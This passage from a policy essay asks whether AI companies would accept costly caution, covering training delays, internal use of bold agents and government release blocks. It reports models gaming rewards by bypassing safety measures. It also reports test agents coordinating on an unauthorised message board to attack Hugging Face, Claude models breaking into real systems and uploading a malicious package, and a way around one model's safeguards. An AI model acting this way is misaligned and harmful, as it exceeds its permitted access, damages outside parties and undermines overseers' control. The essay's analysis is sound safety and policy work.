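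### How much time the delays buy

The delays are estimated to slow AI progress by less than their length suggests. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The estimates assume that a company applies the waiting periods to successive new models.

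| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

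The six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only an estimated 2–3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A waiting period has more effect because it recurs with each new model. But during each wait, researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly weaker. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) made a rougher calculation. He assumed six more generations of Claude before the company could no longer stop its AI, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. This gave a total delay of 84 days, which he still considers hopelessly inadequate.

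These figures make the delay weaker evidence against premise 4. If a pause in training hardly slows a company's progress, it hardly weakens the company's competitive position, so it does not show that the company would accept a large performance tax. Pausing releases may have cost more, since a company earns nothing from customers on a model it isn't selling.

Amodei would like a law that makes every developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own. Häggström objects that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. In its safety policy, Anthropic likewise separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and attributes the difference to the limitations of any single developer. Anthropic therefore thinks some precautions are necessary that it will not take alone.

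Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defended this position with hypothetical numbers. He supposed that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% of the time if another company does. Anthropic would then lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone, because the other company would take the lead.

This reasoning permits a lot of risk. Anthropic would still prefer to race even if rushing had reduced its own chance of success to 61%. A company that reasons this way could justify almost any bold policy by believing that its rivals would do worse. The numbers are also based on rivals continuing to race even if one company slows down, but in Gan's model of three racing labs, the other two slowed somewhat when one did.

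### Why a company might use what it will not sell

A developer could keep the split for customers but abandon it for its own research. Running the exploring policy only to gather data in a sealed simulator respects the split, but having it write code for the company's next model is deployment, even if no customer ever uses the policy.

Extra performance is probably most valuable in a company's own research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

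Suppose a bold research agent provides that speed-up of 1.7, and a cautious one that stops to ask provides 1.5. In six months, the company makes 10.2 months of progress at the old rate with the bold agent and 9 months with the cautious one. Leads are rarely more than a few months, so the difference of 1.2 months is a large part of one. The advantage can also grow, because the company gets a better model sooner and can use it to speed up the next round of research.

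A company also faces fewer obstacles to making an agent less cautious when it uses the agent only internally. No customer compares the agent with a rival's, no sales contract covers its mistakes, and the company does not have to announce changes. A manager can loosen the agent's caution setting for one project.

Other incentives favour caution. If an internal agent damages the company's own code or computers, the company bears nearly the whole loss, unlike a developer whose product harms strangers. Its staff may also understand the agent better than customers would. Anthropic has sometimes delayed internal use. Johnson reports that, according to Amodei, the company limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This is better evidence against premise 4 than a delayed product release would be, because the company gave up performance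 where it was probably worth most.

Even so, many employees are worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

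The companies' staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A company that did this could still sell products that rely on the model, and its researchers could use it in their own work. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A company that withholds a model may therefore have found another way to profit from it.

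An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic is also responsible for how it uses models itself, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Some researchers with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

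Mills's account is based on anonymous sources and concerns strong models rather than exploring ones, but some of the behaviour it describes is reckless. Reinforcement learning has made models better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety measures when cheating earns a higher score. A model that uses a familiar cheat is not exploring, since it may know quite well what the cheat will earn. But a developer that rewards results without penalising such shortcuts could unintentionally end up with a bold internal policy.

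### Harm from models still in testing

An unreleased model can harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

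The split does not protect anyone from the explorer if the test environment is connected to the outside world, even if the company releases only the cautious policy.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents of this kind. Between 30 July and 9 September, it reported four in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, which Gangwar also mentions in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026), Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four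 incidents.

The models' recklessness resembles the kind of boldness relevant to the split, because they acted despite signs that their actions might do real harm. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it is in a simulation. Finishing its task is worth 1, but also causes harm of 5 if the systems are real. Going ahead is worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward continues. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 must consider both possibilities and judge the action by the worse one. There, going ahead is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so it stops.

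However, a developer cannot just use the pessimistic agent in tests of dangerous abilities. These tests are meant to find out what a model could do if it tried, and testers would learn little from an agent that refused to attack a simulated system because it might be real. The tests need bold behaviour, so safety depends mainly on isolating the model.

Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped test environments over the summer. These failures at competing companies are consistent with haste, but also with technical error. The configuration error in Anthropic's tests would have been a mistake even at a company with no rivals.

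Developers may have to pay for harm done by models they have never sold. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the suit succeeds, developers will have more reason to expect this liability, which would strengthen the case for caution in testing and internal use, where sales contracts don't protect outsiders.

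### Governments can block a release

A government can keep a model off the market however profitable its release would be. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that someone apparently found a way around Fable's safeguards shortly afterwards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. They returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that prompted the controls.

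OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called only for voluntary government access to top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies nonetheless face a licensing system in practice.

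These interventions are strong evidence that premise 4 can fail. Neither company's competitive position let it release what it wanted when it wanted. But Anthropic's models were withdrawn because of a way around Fable's safeguards. A government that looks mainly for dangerous capabilities might not notice a developer making an existing agent less cautious without giving it any new ability.

Limits on release can also make internal use more attractive. If a company needs permission to sell a model but not to use it, it can use the model for research while it waits. Amodei proposes letting the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, through a defined process that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees, although he expects disputes because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He thinks even a flawed version of this power would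 be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

A regulator could use such a power only if it knew which models a company was running internally. The company's employees are best placed to find out, along with any outside evaluators who have similar access. Anthropic has given this kind of access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture.
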